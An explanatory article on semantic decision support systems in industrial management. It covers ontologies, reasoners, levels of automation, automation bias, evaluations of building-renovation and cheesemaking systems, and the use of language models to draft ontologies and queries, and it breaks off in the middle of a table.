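# Semantic decision support systems in industrial management: how far to automate, and when it helps the human decision-maker

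## Decision support, models of the plant and levels of automation

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person makes or can overrule. Companies use them to schedule production, plan maintenance, choose suppliers and renovate buildings. A semantic decision support system uses a machine-readable model of the plant, building or business. It derives the courses of action that the model allows and offers some of them to a manager. Anyone who sets one up has to choose how much of the decision to automate, and then find out whether managers decide better with it.

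In a plant that machines pump housings, for example, a milling machine, M4, breaks down on Tuesday morning, and the mechanic expects the repair to take two days. An order for 120 housings is due on Friday. The production manager can move the order to another machine, wait for the repair and run overtime, or send the work to a contract shop.

Software could respond here with a report, a recommendation or an automatic order. A report might list the orders waiting for M4, their due dates and the free hours on every other machine. The manager still has to think of the options, check that they would work, cost them, pick one and issue the instructions. A recommendation might be to move 80 housings to machine M7 and make the other 40 on overtime once M4 is running again, at an extra cost of €3,100. The manager then has to judge whether the advice is sound and carry it out. Her judgement may rest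 on private information, meaning relevant facts that she knows and the system does not, such as a customer telling her on the phone that Monday would do. With an automatic order, the software rewrites the schedule and books the overtime shift itself, and the manager can at most notice the change and reverse it.

The chapter *Automation* (2003) of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. By that definition, even the report automates part of the job, because someone used to have to walk the floor and ask about free hours.

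### Types of decision support system

The breakdown of M4 is a typical problem for decision support because software can calculate machine hours and due dates but not the value of a customer's goodwill. *A Review of Decision Support Systems for Manufacturing Systems* (Felsberger, Oberegger and Reiner, 2016) traces this distinction to Herbert Simon, who in 1960 placed decisions on a continuum from "programmed" ones, which are routine and well structured, to "non-programmed" ones, which are new and ill structured. Under the definitions it collects, a system counts as a decision support system only if it addresses problems in which at least one stage is not fully structured.

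The same review adopts Haettenschwiler's distinction between passive, active and cooperative systems. A passive system, like the report on free machine hours, supports the decision but cannot produce a suggestion. An active system can produce one, such as the advice to use M7 and overtime. A cooperative system also lets the manager change the suggestion and send it back, then checks and refines the changed version and returns it. If the manager removed the overtime because the crew had worked the last two weekends, a cooperative system would find that 40 housings would miss the Friday deadline and might propose sending them to the contract shop.

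Another common classification, Daniel Power's, sorts systems by what they mainly rely on. A data-driven system searches and summarises records, such as the history of M4's faults. A model-driven system runs an optimisation or simulation, for example to plan next week's schedule. Document-driven systems retrieve texts such as the repair manual, and communication-driven systems connect the people who have to agree. A knowledge-driven system stores knowledge about a field in machine-readable form and applies it to find solutions. Early examples were expert systems, which were collections of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Felsberger and colleagues describe these systems as widely used for scheduling production.

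Semantic systems are knowledge-driven decision support systems. Fenz (2020), in *Supporting Complex Decision Making by Semantic Technologies*, describes them as combining an ontology with a reasoning engine.

### Ontology, knowledge graph and reasoner

An ontology is a formal definition of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules they obey. *Problem Formulation in Knowledge Discovery via Data Analytics (KDDA)*, a paper on environmental risk management, uses a common definition of an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". Formal means that a computer can process it, explicit means that somebody has written down the concepts and constraints, and shared means that the people who use it agree on them. The need for agreement is easy to underrate. If the planning department counts a machine as available when it is switched on, and maintenance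 counts it as available when it has passed inspection, the two need to agree on one meaning before software can reason about availability.

For the pump plant, the ontology would contain classes such as machine, operator, operation, order and supplier, and relations such as "is certified for" and "needs". It would also contain rules. One rule might define a rerouting candidate as a machine that has at least as many axes as the operation needs, holds the required tolerance, has free hours before the due date and has a certified operator on shift.

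The knowledge graph stores facts about particular things as statements that link one thing to another, such as "M7 has five axes", "M7 has 20 free hours before Friday", "Ines is certified for M7" and "Ines works the late shift this week". The ontology usually determines which kinds of statement the graph can contain and what they mean.

A reasoner is a program that derives what logically follows from the ontology and the facts. Given the rule and the statements above, it classifies M7 as a rerouting candidate for the housings and leaves out M2, which has only three axes. Nobody has to enter "M7 can replace M4" by hand. If each housing takes 15 minutes, M7's 20 free hours are enough for 80 of them, and the remaining 40 need ten hours elsewhere.

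A programmer could write the same check into ordinary scheduling software, but Fenz gives several reasons for using an ontology. A company can define the domain once and reuse the definition in similar cases at little extra cost. Ontologies in the standard Web Ontology Language (OWL) work with many editors and reasoners, so the company does not depend on one vendor. The underlying logic can also handle requirements that contain alternatives. In his example, a building that is ready for a heat pump must have floor or wall heating, a surface collector or a deep borehole, and a strong enough connection to the power grid.

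The facts and rules about the plant make up the modelled environment, which the system uses to check and compare options. A system like Fenz's then combines the measures that pass the check into strategies, each offered as one option. Rerouting, overtime and outsourcing can be used alone or in combination, which gives seven possible strategies (2³ − 1) before anyone decides how many housings go where. The system attaches costs and benefits to each strategy, and the manager sorts and filters the list.

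All of these strategies are feasible in the modelled environment, but not necessarily in the plant itself. If Ines called in sick at six in the morning and nobody updated the graph, the reasoner will still pass M7, reasoning correctly from outdated data.

Systems with this general design also exist outside factories. *Collaborative decision support and documentation in chemical safety with KnowSEC* describes one that the chemicals unit of the German Environment Agency has used regularly since 2012. Its graph holds more than six million statements about substances, and scoring rules, decision trees and workflows add conclusions to it. In manufacturing, *Knowledge Graphs for Supporting Group Decision Making in Manufacturing Industries*, by Mittermeier, Senington and colleagues, addresses optimisation with several goals, which usually produces many trade-off solutions. The group choosing among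 them needs to be able to trace how it reached its choice. *Ontology- and Data-Driven Circularity Assessment of Waste-Derived Rigid PVC-u* presents a framework for recycling rigid PVC that joins separate ontologies for materials, processes, quality, sustainability, costs and decisions in one system.

It is harder to say how common such systems are. For *The Use of Semantic Web Technologies for Decision Support*, Blomqvist (2014) surveyed the literature and interviewed practitioners. She found the technologies being used to integrate information and to represent and reason over knowledge. Olivier Bodenreider, who reviewed the survey for the journal, took its main conclusion to be that uptake was "modest at best". That judgement is more than a decade old and rests partly on only seven interviews.

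### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known way to describe how much a computer does is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases the slightly reworded version that most later writers use and applies it to the failure of M4.

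| Level | What the computer does | In the pump plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | The manager works out a plan herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The system lists all feasible strategies |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It shows the three cheapest that meet the Friday deadline |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends M7 plus overtime |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It rewrites the schedule when the manager clicks "approve" |
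| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It rewrites the schedule at noon unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It rewrites the schedule and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She learns of the change if she queries the system |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It messages her only when its own criteria call for it |
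| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It runs the schedule without her |

Levels 2 to 6 fit the definition of decision support because the manager makes the decision or can stop it in time. From level 7 upwards, the decision takes effect before she hears of it, and she may never hear of it. A plant could still let her reverse it, but the contract shop may have started cutting metal by then.

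According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels-of-automation scale was a response to the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the book says that was never its purpose.

The scale also has a gap, because it describes choosing and acting but little of the work that comes before them. The plain report on free machine hours offers no options, so it belongs at level 1, the same level as having no software. Yet the report may have saved the manager an hour of phone calls.

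Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a low or a high level:

- Information acquisition: gathering the facts, for example reading machine states and order data.
- Information analysis: working out what the facts imply, for example that M4's failure puts the Friday order at risk and that M7 could take part of it.
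- Decision and action selection: choosing among the options.
- Action implementation: carrying the choice out, here by changing the schedule, calling in the crew or placing the outside order.

Researchers call the combination of the two dimensions the degree of automation. It rises when automation extends to later stages or does more within a stage.

Management writers use an older division of the same process, going back to Simon: intelligence (finding and formulating the problem), design (developing alternatives), choice and implementation. The two schemes mostly line up, but none of the four stages corresponds to Simon's design phase, to which much of a semantic system's work belongs. In the four-stage scheme, deriving which measures are feasible counts as analysis, and presenting the resulting strategies to the manager is already a low level of automation in the choosing stage.

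A typical semantic system therefore automates much of the analysis but hardly any of the action. It may check every machine, operator and supplier against every rule unaided, then show the manager a list and stop. One practical reason for this design is that analysis needs only permission to read the plant's data, while action needs permission to change the schedule and commit money. Another is that a wrong entry on a list does no harm if the manager spots it, whereas a wrong order to the contract shop binds the company. Leaving the choice to the manager also lets her correct it, using information the system lacks, before anything happens. A machine that carries out a hand-written program to the letter does the opposite, automating action and leaving the analysis to people.

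Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale for a related reason. Because it runs from human control to computer autonomy, any increase in automation appears to reduce human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The cooperative system in the pump plant would be an example, since the computer does all the calculating while the manager sets the limits, rejects what she dislikes and makes the decision.

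The stages and levels are useful as a vocabulary, but it is less certain that they predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex industrial settings, agree with their critic Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do there.

### Following advice too readily, and not readily enough

When the manager makes the final decision, the result depends on how she treats the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and discount evidence against it, produces two kinds of error.

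An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, the system recommends machine M7, which the manager saw that morning with its spindle in pieces, and she approves the plan anyway because the screen lists M7 as available. An error of omission is missing something that the aid did not flag. For example, a manager stops doing her own rounds because the system's alarms for machines drifting out of tolerance have always been reliable. When a sensor fails on machine M9, no alarm comes, and M9 produces scrap until the evening.

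Negative consultation is a narrower term, covering only cases where a person who was right switches to the system's wrong answer. If the manager had rightly planned to outsource the housings but changed her mind when she saw the recommendation of M7, the system made her decision worse. If she had held no view beforehand, she would have committed the same error of commission, but it would not count as negative consultation because she had no right answer to abandon. Counting negative consultations therefore requires recording what people would have decided before they see the advice.

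The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A manager who has ignored the system since it produced one absurd schedule in March may be an example. But overriding a recommendation, whether by changing or rejecting it, does not by itself show aversion. The manager who keeps the order off M7 because she has seen the dismantled spindle is using information the system lacks, and the plant benefits. In the log, her override looks the same as one by a colleague who simply distrusts the software. The log also does not show whether a manager who accepted a recommendation checked it first.

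### What it means for a system to help

Vendors, engineers and managers can mean different things when they say a system helps. The most demanding meaning is that it leads to better decisions. In the pump plant, better decisions would lower the total cost over many breakdowns, including overtime and penalties for late delivery. This kind of help is also the hardest to measure, because nobody sees what the rejected strategy would have cost.

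Faster decisions are much easier to document. Fenz timed a semantic system for renovating single buildings in 38 test runs with experts. They took 17 minutes on average, compared with 94 using conventional energy-certificate software. Nearly all of the difference came from the time spent finding options, which fell from 75 minutes to 2. Making the decision took 6 minutes instead of 9. In tests of a related system for groups of buildings, deciding took 15 minutes with or without the system. The experts confirmed that the suggestions were feasible and matched what they expected, but Fenz did not measure whether the renovations they chose were better.

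A system can also help by widening the range of options. Fenz's third system, which recommends information security measures, saved no time but offered a deeper and broader range of strategies than conventional tools. Whether more options help is debatable. Some users of the three systems criticised the breadth, and the building software sometimes proposed combinations of materials that were technically correct but not normally used by builders. Felsberger and colleagues state that the aim of a decision process is to find the alternative that best fits the goals, not to generate as many as possible. Still, a longer list helps if it contains a good strategy that the manager would have overlooked, and Fenz reports that this happened with the groups of buildings.

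Reduced workload is a separate benefit. A manager who reaches the same decision in the same time but with less strain is still better off, particularly if she has three other machines to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues treat mental workload as one of their main criteria for judging automation. Their other criteria include how well the person still understands the situation, whether she grows complacent and whether her skills decline, all of which automation can make worse.

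The last meaning concerns whether the manager can cope when the model is out of date or the server is down. A system may improve ordinary decisions and still leave the manager worse prepared for these failures. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with the human operator that it was meant to remove. She describes the usual approach as leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A manager who has approved the system's schedules for two years may have to build one from scratch when the system fails, probably under conditions that are already difficult.

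Whichever meaning one picks, a fair test compares the manager alone, the system alone, and the two together. Suppose that over 100 breakdowns the manager alone would find the cheapest workable strategy 70 times, the system alone 80 times, and the two together 76 times. The system then helps the manager, but the two together make four fewer good decisions than the system would alone. If the two together reached 88, each would be correcting some of the other's mistakes, and there would be a case for keeping both. A company that measures only the manager alone and the two together would see an improvement in either case, and could not tell whether the manager's involvement helps.

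The performance of the system alone can be hard to define, because a semantic system that lists options without choosing one makes no decision to score. The tester then has to add a rule, such as always taking the cheapest strategy that meets the deadline. A manager working without the system usually still has spreadsheets and older software. Fenz's timings compare experts using older tools with experts using the new one, and they include no run in which the system chose by itself.

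## Building the model and deriving the options from it

Someone has to build the model before a company can test whether a semantic system helps its managers. The model largely determines which options the managers will see, because the reasoner can return only those that the model contains and its rules allow.

Fenz proposes a six-step method for building an ontology for a complex decision. He argues that earlier methods help people build general ontologies or work on them in groups, but give no explicit guidance for this task. His method therefore begins with the decision, and the modellers add only what they need for it.

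### The six steps

1. State the decision problem. For a building, the question might be which energy-saving measures have the best ratio of benefit to cost. In the pump plant, it might be which mix of rerouting, overtime and outsourcing gets a late order out at the lowest extra cost.
2. Review the knowledge sources, such as laws, guidelines, handbooks and knowledge of the process. This step ends when the modellers fully understand how to find a solution. To choose insulation, for example, they have to know how engineers calculate a building's heating demand.
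3. Model the relevant parameters in the abstract, as classes and relations.
4. Write logical definitions that link the present situation to possible solutions, then run a reasoner and correct the definitions until it classifies test cases properly.
5. Integrate the data: actual products with their prices and properties, information on what is compatible with what, and legal limits.
6. Enter a real case and have experts check the output.

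This order saves work because a faulty definition is easier to find in step 4, with a handful of test facts, than after step 5, when the graph holds thousands of products.

A project can easily grow too large in step 3, and Fenz explicitly rules out modelling the whole domain. The model needs classes for the present state (the old boiler, the roof, the heating demand), classes for possible solutions (new boilers with their cost and efficiency) and classes that connect the two, such as "candidate for a new heating system". In the pump plant, the modellers can leave out the purchase price of M7 because it does not affect whether M7 can take over the housings by Friday.

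The calculations that a system has to run are a good guide to what is relevant. *SEMERGY* (Pont, Ghiassi and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team chose the data model for Semergy, the system for renovating single buildings. They listed the inputs that existing energy-calculation programs need, then compared the list with two standard formats for building data. They rejected the Industry Foundation Classes because that format does not organise a building by its spaces, as most of the calculations require, and Green Building XML because they could not extend it with more detailed descriptions of materials. Instead, they expanded a less widely used model from the 1990s that researchers had designed for building simulation. Exchanging data with other software was harder without an industry standard, so the team worked out a conversion from Green Building XML to make it somewhat easier.

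For step 5, the same team combined two online databases of building products, merging the entries for products listed in both. They then added prices from manufacturers' and resellers' websites. They also attached some properties, such as where in a building a material can go, to whole classes of products. A new insulation board inherits these properties once somebody files it under the right class.

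### A definition for gas heating

Fenz illustrates step 4 with a building that might get a modern gas heating system. The building is a candidate if it has a chimney for the exhaust, access to the gas network and a heat distribution system that works with gas heating, meaning floor heating, wall heating or radiators. OWL rests on description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes. In its notation, with simplified English names, the definition looks like this:

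GasHeatingCandidate ≡ Building ⊓ ∃has.Chimney ⊓ ∃has.GasAccess ⊓ ∃has.(FloorHeating ⊔ WallHeating ⊔ Radiator)

⊓ means "and", and ⊔ means "or". ∃has.Chimney stands for everything that has at least one chimney. The sign ≡ means that the two sides describe the same class, so a building is a candidate if and only if it meets all the conditions.

A beginner could easily write ⊑ ("is a kind of") in place of ≡. The conditions would then be necessary but not sufficient. The reasoner could infer that a candidate building has a chimney, but it could not infer that a building is a candidate from its chimney, gas access and radiators, so the gas option would never appear on a list. Fenz's pattern for these definitions therefore requires an equivalence.

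Suppose the graph contains the following facts about a house, H1:

- H1 is a building.
- H1 has C1, and C1 is a chimney.
- H1 has G1, and G1 is an access point to the gas network.
- H1 has P1, and P1 is a panel radiator.

Suppose also that the ontology lists panel radiators as a kind of radiator. The reasoner infers that P1 is a radiator, so H1 has one of the three accepted distribution systems. C1 and G1 satisfy the other two conditions, so the reasoner classifies H1 as a candidate for gas heating. A house with a chimney and gas access but only electric storage heaters would not qualify on the recorded facts.

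Each measure has its own candidate class, and a building can belong to several. In Fenz's sample output, the reasoner suggests insulating the outer walls, switching to a modern gas heating system and putting solar panels on the roof.

### From single measures to strategies

The system then combines the measures that passed into strategies. Fenz's three measures give seven strategies, as did the three in the pump plant. If H1 also qualified for a heat pump, there would be 15 strategies, four of which would include both the heat pump and the gas heating. An owner who wants only one heating system could choose from the other 11.

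The definition of a gas-heating candidate applies to one measure at a time, so it cannot remove those four. Removing them requires another rule for which measures exclude each other. The pump plant has the same problem if two late orders each fit into M7's 20 free hours but do not fit together. Fenz says the main benefit of his method is that every strategy on the list meets the technical and financial requirements, but that holds only if the model also covers how the measures affect one another.

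The number of combinations can also become unmanageable. For a two-storey family house with a heated basement, Semergy has 268 candidate constructions for the outer walls, 467 for the roof and 250 for the basement ceiling. Including the other parts of the house, there are 2.16 × 10¹⁸ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 68 years to check them all.

Semergy therefore limits the search to a few renovation designs that its developers specified for each type of old construction, along with the materials allowed in each layer. The system calculates heat loss and moisture for the resulting constructions and discards those that fail. For one historical attic floor, it suggests three designs, which differ mainly in whether the insulation goes on both sides or only below. If a design has no vapour barrier and carries a risk of condensation, the system keeps it only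 with materials that can absorb the moisture without damage.

An optimisation procedure then searches for combinations across the whole building that do well on heating demand, environmental impact and investment cost. According to Pont and colleagues, it approximates the Pareto-optimal designs, where improving any one of these criteria would worsen at least one other. Because the result is only an approximation, the procedure may miss a good strategy even when the model contains every part of it.

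Ecocities, the related system for groups of buildings, uses coarser choices, such as three window qualities and ten heating systems, but still considers 218,700 strategies for each building.

### How the model can be wrong

One common fault is a missing rule. The definition of a gas-heating candidate above leaves out Fenz's requirement, stated elsewhere in the same paper, that the gas connection have enough capacity for the building's heating and hot water. A large house with a chimney, radiators and a small gas connection would therefore wrongly qualify under the shorter definition. The fault becomes apparent when an expert rejects the option on sight or, if no expert checks, when the installer rejects it later. Adding the rule takes some care, because standard OWL can compare a building's capacity with a fixed number but has no built-in way to compare it with the same building's demand.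 The modellers would probably have to calculate the spare capacity in another program and enter the result as a fact.

A rule that is too strict is harder to notice, because users don't see the good options it removes. In Britain, for example, many condensing boilers release their exhaust through an outside wall, so the chimney condition would exclude houses that could have gas heating.

Test cases can reveal both faults if they include near misses. For the gas-heating definition, the modellers could enter one building that meets every condition and several others that each fail exactly one. If a building without gas access still comes out as a candidate, they know which condition to check. They also need real buildings that already have gas heating, since all of these should pass.

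Stale data, such as a shift plan that still lists a sick operator, produces wrong options even if the rules are perfect. The manager may discover an outdated price only when a supplier quotes a different one. Semergy keeps links to the websites its product data came from so that it can update the data regularly. Pont and colleagues add that this works only while the websites keep the same structure. If a website changed its layout, the update could fail and leave the old prices in the graph.

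The system can't suggest an option that nobody modelled. If the pump plant's ontology contains only rerouting, overtime and outsourcing, the system will never suggest asking the customer whether Monday would do. Experts who review the list in step 6 may not notice the omission, because every option on the list is feasible. They are more likely to notice it if they first write down their own options and then compare the two lists. Fenz reports only strategies that Ecocities found and people had overlooked, not whether people found good ones that Ecocities had missed.

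### Unknown facts and closed-world checks

Missing facts need separate treatment because OWL reasoners work under the open-world assumption, in which an unrecorded fact is unknown rather than false. Most company software makes the opposite, closed-world assumption, so if the stock database has no entry for a certain bolt, the program reports that none are in stock.

If somebody deletes the chimney from H1's record, the reasoner no longer classifies H1 as a candidate for gas heating, but it does not infer that H1 is unsuitable. The gas option disappears from the list, just as it would if a surveyor had confirmed that the house has no chimney. The owner cannot tell from the list whether gas heating is impossible or nobody has checked for a chimney.

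The assumption causes more trouble when a rule depends on something being absent. Suppose the rules allow external insulation only on buildings without heritage protection. Clerks usually record that a building is protected, but rarely that it is not. The reasoner cannot infer that the remaining buildings are unprotected, so it leaves external insulation off the list for nearly all of them. A programmer could restore the option by treating a blank as "not protected", but the system would then also offer it for any protected building whose status the clerks had forgotten to record.

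The reasoner also uses a requirement in the ontology to infer new facts, not to check the data. If the ontology states that every building has a heat distribution system and H1's record contains none, the reasoner infers that H1 has an unnamed one instead of raising an error. If a building can have at most one gas connection and the graph contains two, the reasoner infers that both names refer to the same connection, unless someone has stated that they are different.

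The modellers can find such gaps with the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for checking what is actually in the graph. The current standard dates from 2017, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of its successor. A modeller writes a "shape" that describes a proper record. It might require every building to have at least one recorded heat distribution system. If H1 has none, the validator's report identifies H1, the kind of constraint that failed and how serious the problem is. The modeller can add a message such as "Ask the owner about the radiators". A "closed" shape also flags any property not on an approved list, which catches misspelt names.

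Some houses have no chimney, so a shape should require every building to have an entry for "chimney status" rather than a chimney. The entry's values are "present", "absent" and "not inspected". The validator then flags only blank entries, and the screen can show "excluded: no chimney" separately from "waiting for inspection".

The result of the check can also depend on whether it runs before or after the reasoner. W3C allows validators to use inferred facts but does not require them to. A check on the raw data may therefore report that a value is missing when the reasoner would have supplied it. The modeller can specify in the shapes which kind of inference they need, and a validator that does not support it must signal a failure.

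Semergy fills in some unknown facts with defaults. If owners do not know what their walls are made of, it assumes a construction typical of the year the house was built, which they can accept or change. This keeps options on the list that would otherwise drop out, but the calculated savings then rest partly on a guess. If a previous owner insulated the walls in the 1990s, for example, the savings shown for insulating them may be too high. A company that uses defaults should mark them as assumptions in the graph, so that people can check the important ones before spending money.

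Closed-world checks do not solve the other problems. A complete record can still be out of date. A shape can require a last inspection date and flag dates before a cut-off, but it cannot establish whether the entry is still true. It also cannot reveal options missing from the ontology.

### The time savings and their limits

Fenz timed both building systems against conventional tools. The table shows the average time in minutes for each step, based on 38 test runs for Semergy and seven for Ecocities.

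| Task | Semergy | Energy-certificate tools | Ecocities | Energy-certificate tools and Excel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering building data | 9 | 10 | 370 | 330 |
| Finding options | 2 | 75 | 47 | 1,350 |
| Making the decision | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 17 | 94 | 432 | 1,695 |

The conventional tools calculate a building's energy performance but do not search for improvements. An expert has to change one value at a time, such as the thickness of the wall insulation, and judge whether the measures are compatible. Nobody could do this for every combination, so Fenz capped the manual search at 15 options for Semergy and 150 for Ecocities, based on his estimate that an expert would consider about 15 combinations per building in practice.

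However, the size of the saving depends on how many options the expert examines. At 75 minutes for 15 options, each takes five minutes. An expert who examined only five would finish in about 44 minutes, and Semergy would save 27 minutes instead of 77.

The figures for Ecocities are weaker, because Fenz extrapolated part of the manual time. Working out the effect of a single change by hand took nine minutes on average, and Fenz multiplied this by 150 options to get the 1,350 minutes in the table. Entering the data took 40 minutes longer with Ecocities than with the conventional tools, and the system's search took 47 minutes. On these numbers, comparing nine options or fewer would be faster by hand.

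AURUM, the information security system that saved no time, went through 18 test runs with experts and end users. Fenz reports that it widened the range of strategies but gives no measurements to support this.

These timings exclude the work of building the model, and Fenz does not report how long that took. If a team spent 1,000 hours on a system like Semergy, people would have to use it on about 780 buildings, saving 77 minutes on each, to recover that time. Fenz defines complex decisions as unique ones, so a semantic system saves time overall only if many unique decisions have enough in common to share a model. Decisions about renovations do, and perhaps those about machine breakdowns, but decisions about where to build a new factory probably do not.

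The evaluation was also not independent. Fenz is one of Semergy's developers, and Xylem Technologies calls the study "our paper" in *ESWC2020 Award*, a notice on its website reporting that the study won the conference's prize for the best in-use paper. Fenz gives averages without their spread, so it is unclear how much the experts differed. More importantly, the timings do not show whether people chose better renovations. To test this, he could have asked independent engineers to rate the costs and savings of both groups' renovation plans without telling them which came from Semergy.

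### A semantic system for cheesemakers

Semergy's knowledge comes mostly from product databases and building physics. In many factories, experienced staff hold the most useful knowledge, and the company loses it when they leave. *Integrating collective know-how for multicriteria decision support in agrifood chains* (Buche, Couteaux and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that French cheesemakers use to preserve such knowledge and to correct faults in their cheese. At the time, 13 organisations that make cheeses with a protected designation of origin were using it in production, with more than 60 users.

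The technicians who make a particular cheese draw a mind map for each fault. The map for excessive salting branches into possible causes, such as too much salt in the brine, and each branch ends in an action, such as diluting the brine. A program translates the maps into a knowledge graph, so the technicians do not have to write description logic, but they do have to follow some simple conventions in the maps. The graph's ontology includes situations, causes, actions and "levers", the parts of the process that actions change. It can also express that a fault arises only when two causes occur together, or that one cause makes another worse.

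A cheesemaker with salty cheese can filter the 15 recorded actions by how effective they are and how much the technicians agree on them. The remaining actions include diluting the brine and shortening the brining time. To check for side effects before choosing, the cheesemaker can have the system search the maps of other faults for actions that use the same lever. For brining time, it finds four faults, including insufficient salting and brown paste, for which the technicians recommend longer brining. Shorter brining might cause one of these faults, so diluting the brine may be safer. The formal definition of this check requires only that the actions use the same lever, so the cheesemaker still has to determine whether they change it in opposite directions.

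The technicians also provide the effectiveness ratings. Each rates an action from A (very effective) to D (no effect) and states how often they have used it. The system converts this frequency into a weight: 0.5 for never, 2 for rarely, 5 for sometimes and 10 for often. In one example, two technicians who have rarely used an action rate it A and C, and a third who has sometimes used it rates it B. The weights add up to 9, so A receives 2/9 of the total, B 5/9 and C 2/9. The system takes the range of grades between the 10th and 90th percentiles, here A to C, and converts the grades into stars, from three for A to none for D. The average is two stars, and the screen also shows the range from one to three because the technicians disagree.

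The weights affect only which grades fall within the range, and every grade in the range then counts equally. If one technician has rarely used an action and rates it A, while another has used it often and rates it B, the action gets two and a half stars, although the more experienced technician would give it two.

Buche and colleagues compared these calculated ratings with ratings that a group of five technicians agreed on in discussion. Only 5 of 88 (5.7 percent) differed substantially. But the researchers counted a difference only if it spanned at least two grades, so a difference between "very effective" and "moderately effective" did not count. The same five technicians had supplied the individual ratings. In practice, the technicians discuss every calculated rating at monthly meetings before it enters the system, which gives them a chance to correct it.

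A separate test with 15 people from three cheese chains examined whether the system helps users find the right information. They listed 39 percent of the recommended actions for a fault without the system and 66.5 percent after using it. Ten of them also had to give the measurements that confirm a fault, such as the salt content above which a cheese counts as too salty. Their share of correct answers rose from about 18 to 76 percent. These gains are unsurprising because the system contains the answers, but the result is still useful for dairies with high staff turnover, where a new technician may not know whom to ask.

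The prototype was not finished during these tests, so nobody tested the filters or the check for side effects. Buche and colleagues expect the check to do well too, because searching more than 100 maps by hand would be an enormous task. That is a good reason to automate the search, but it does not show that the warnings are correct or that cheesemakers act on them sensibly. The tests also did not measure whether the cheese improved.

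## Adding a language model

Few managers can query a knowledge graph themselves. To find the machines that could take over the pump housings, somebody has to write a query in a formal language such as SPARQL or Cypher, using the exact names the modellers gave the classes and relations. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can write the query from a question in the manager's own words. It can also draft the ontology from documents, phrase the answer, and choose or carry out the action.

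Adding a language model makes a semantic system easier to use and lets it cover more. A planner who has never seen the ontology can ask which machines are free, and the graph can take in hundreds of documents that nobody has time to model by hand. But a language model's mistakes read as fluently as its correct statements. It also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers at different times. A reasoner always derives the same conclusions from the same facts and rules. The graph can catch some of the language model's errors, but which ones depends on what the model is used for.

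### Drafting the ontology

To build an ontology of metal casting, a foundry would normally need experts to mark the terms and relations in papers and handbooks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Graph*, gave this work to GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They tested it on 30 paragraphs in which people had already marked 590 terms and 481 relations.

With instructions alone, the model returned only 142 terms and 36 relations. When each prompt also contained 16 worked examples, it found 336 of the marked terms and 271 of the relations. It did best after fine-tuning (further training) on 173 short annotated texts, when it found 517 terms and 353 relations, along with 54 relations that did not match the marked ones.

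In 17 of those 54, the model gave the relation the wrong name. From a statement that cast iron may lack mechanical strength, the model recorded that cast iron "has property" mechanical strength, probably because "has property" was common in the training texts and "lacks" never appeared. Liu and colleagues point out that such errors often keep the meaning, but this one reverses it.

A reasoner would accept the statement about cast iron, because it contradicts nothing else in the ontology. A SHACL check against a list of approved relation names would help where the version with worked examples wrote "produced by" and "used in" instead of "processed by", which the annotators had used consistently. Neither check can establish whether a statement is true or whether the model has left something out. Missed synonyms are particularly awkward, because if a graph stores "melting point" and "melting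 temperature" as separate properties, a query for one will miss the values under the other. Even the fine-tuned model recognised only 10 of 22 synonym pairs.

Experts therefore reviewed the draft and judged 93 percent of the relations correct. The finished ontology has 273 concepts and 620 relations, but it lacks definitions like the one for a gas-heating candidate. Somebody would still have to write those before a reasoner could derive any options.

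### Turning a request into a query

One way to limit errors in the query is to have the language model fill in a fixed form, from which an ordinary program builds the query. *Intent-Driven Smart Manufacturing Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Jradi, Violos and colleagues, 2026) does this for three logistics tasks, such as updating a fleet schedule or requesting empty containers. A user might ask for a schedule update within 5 seconds that uses no more than 65 percent of the computer's memory. The model sorts this request into fields for the goal, the trigger, the action and its constraints.

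They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, a small open model from late 2023, on requests they wrote from templates and varied with ChatGPT. On 150 test requests, 89.33 percent of the completed forms matched the reference exactly. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 18.41 percent when given three examples and zero when given none. The zero score means little because the published instruction does not describe the form.

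The exact-match rate implies that 16 of the 150 forms contained at least one error. All 16 were valid forms, so a format check would not have caught the errors. The error rate would probably be higher with real managers, because their wording would not come from the templates.

Jradi and colleagues also use the completed form to update values in the knowledge graph. If the model misreads a limit of 65 percent as 95, the wrong figure could then turn up in later queries too. A company can avoid this by letting the language model read the graph but not write to it. It is unclear how well the link to the graph works, because the paper describes it as built in the method section but as future work in the introduction, and none of the results test it.

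When a language model writes the query directly, the database will reject a malformed query. A misspelt name is more dangerous, because the query may return an empty list, which looks as if no machine were available. A program can catch misspelt names by comparing every name in the query with the ontology, but it cannot check whether the query matches what the manager meant.

### One question, step by step

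On Tuesday, the production manager types: "Can we still ship the housings on Friday without going outside?" By "outside" she means the contract shop.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The language model identifies the order for 120 housings, the truck that leaves on Friday morning and the ban on outsourcing | It picks another order, or takes "Friday" to mean the end of the day |
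| Query | It asks the graph for rerouting candidates and their free hours before the truck leaves | It misspells a relation and gets an empty list |
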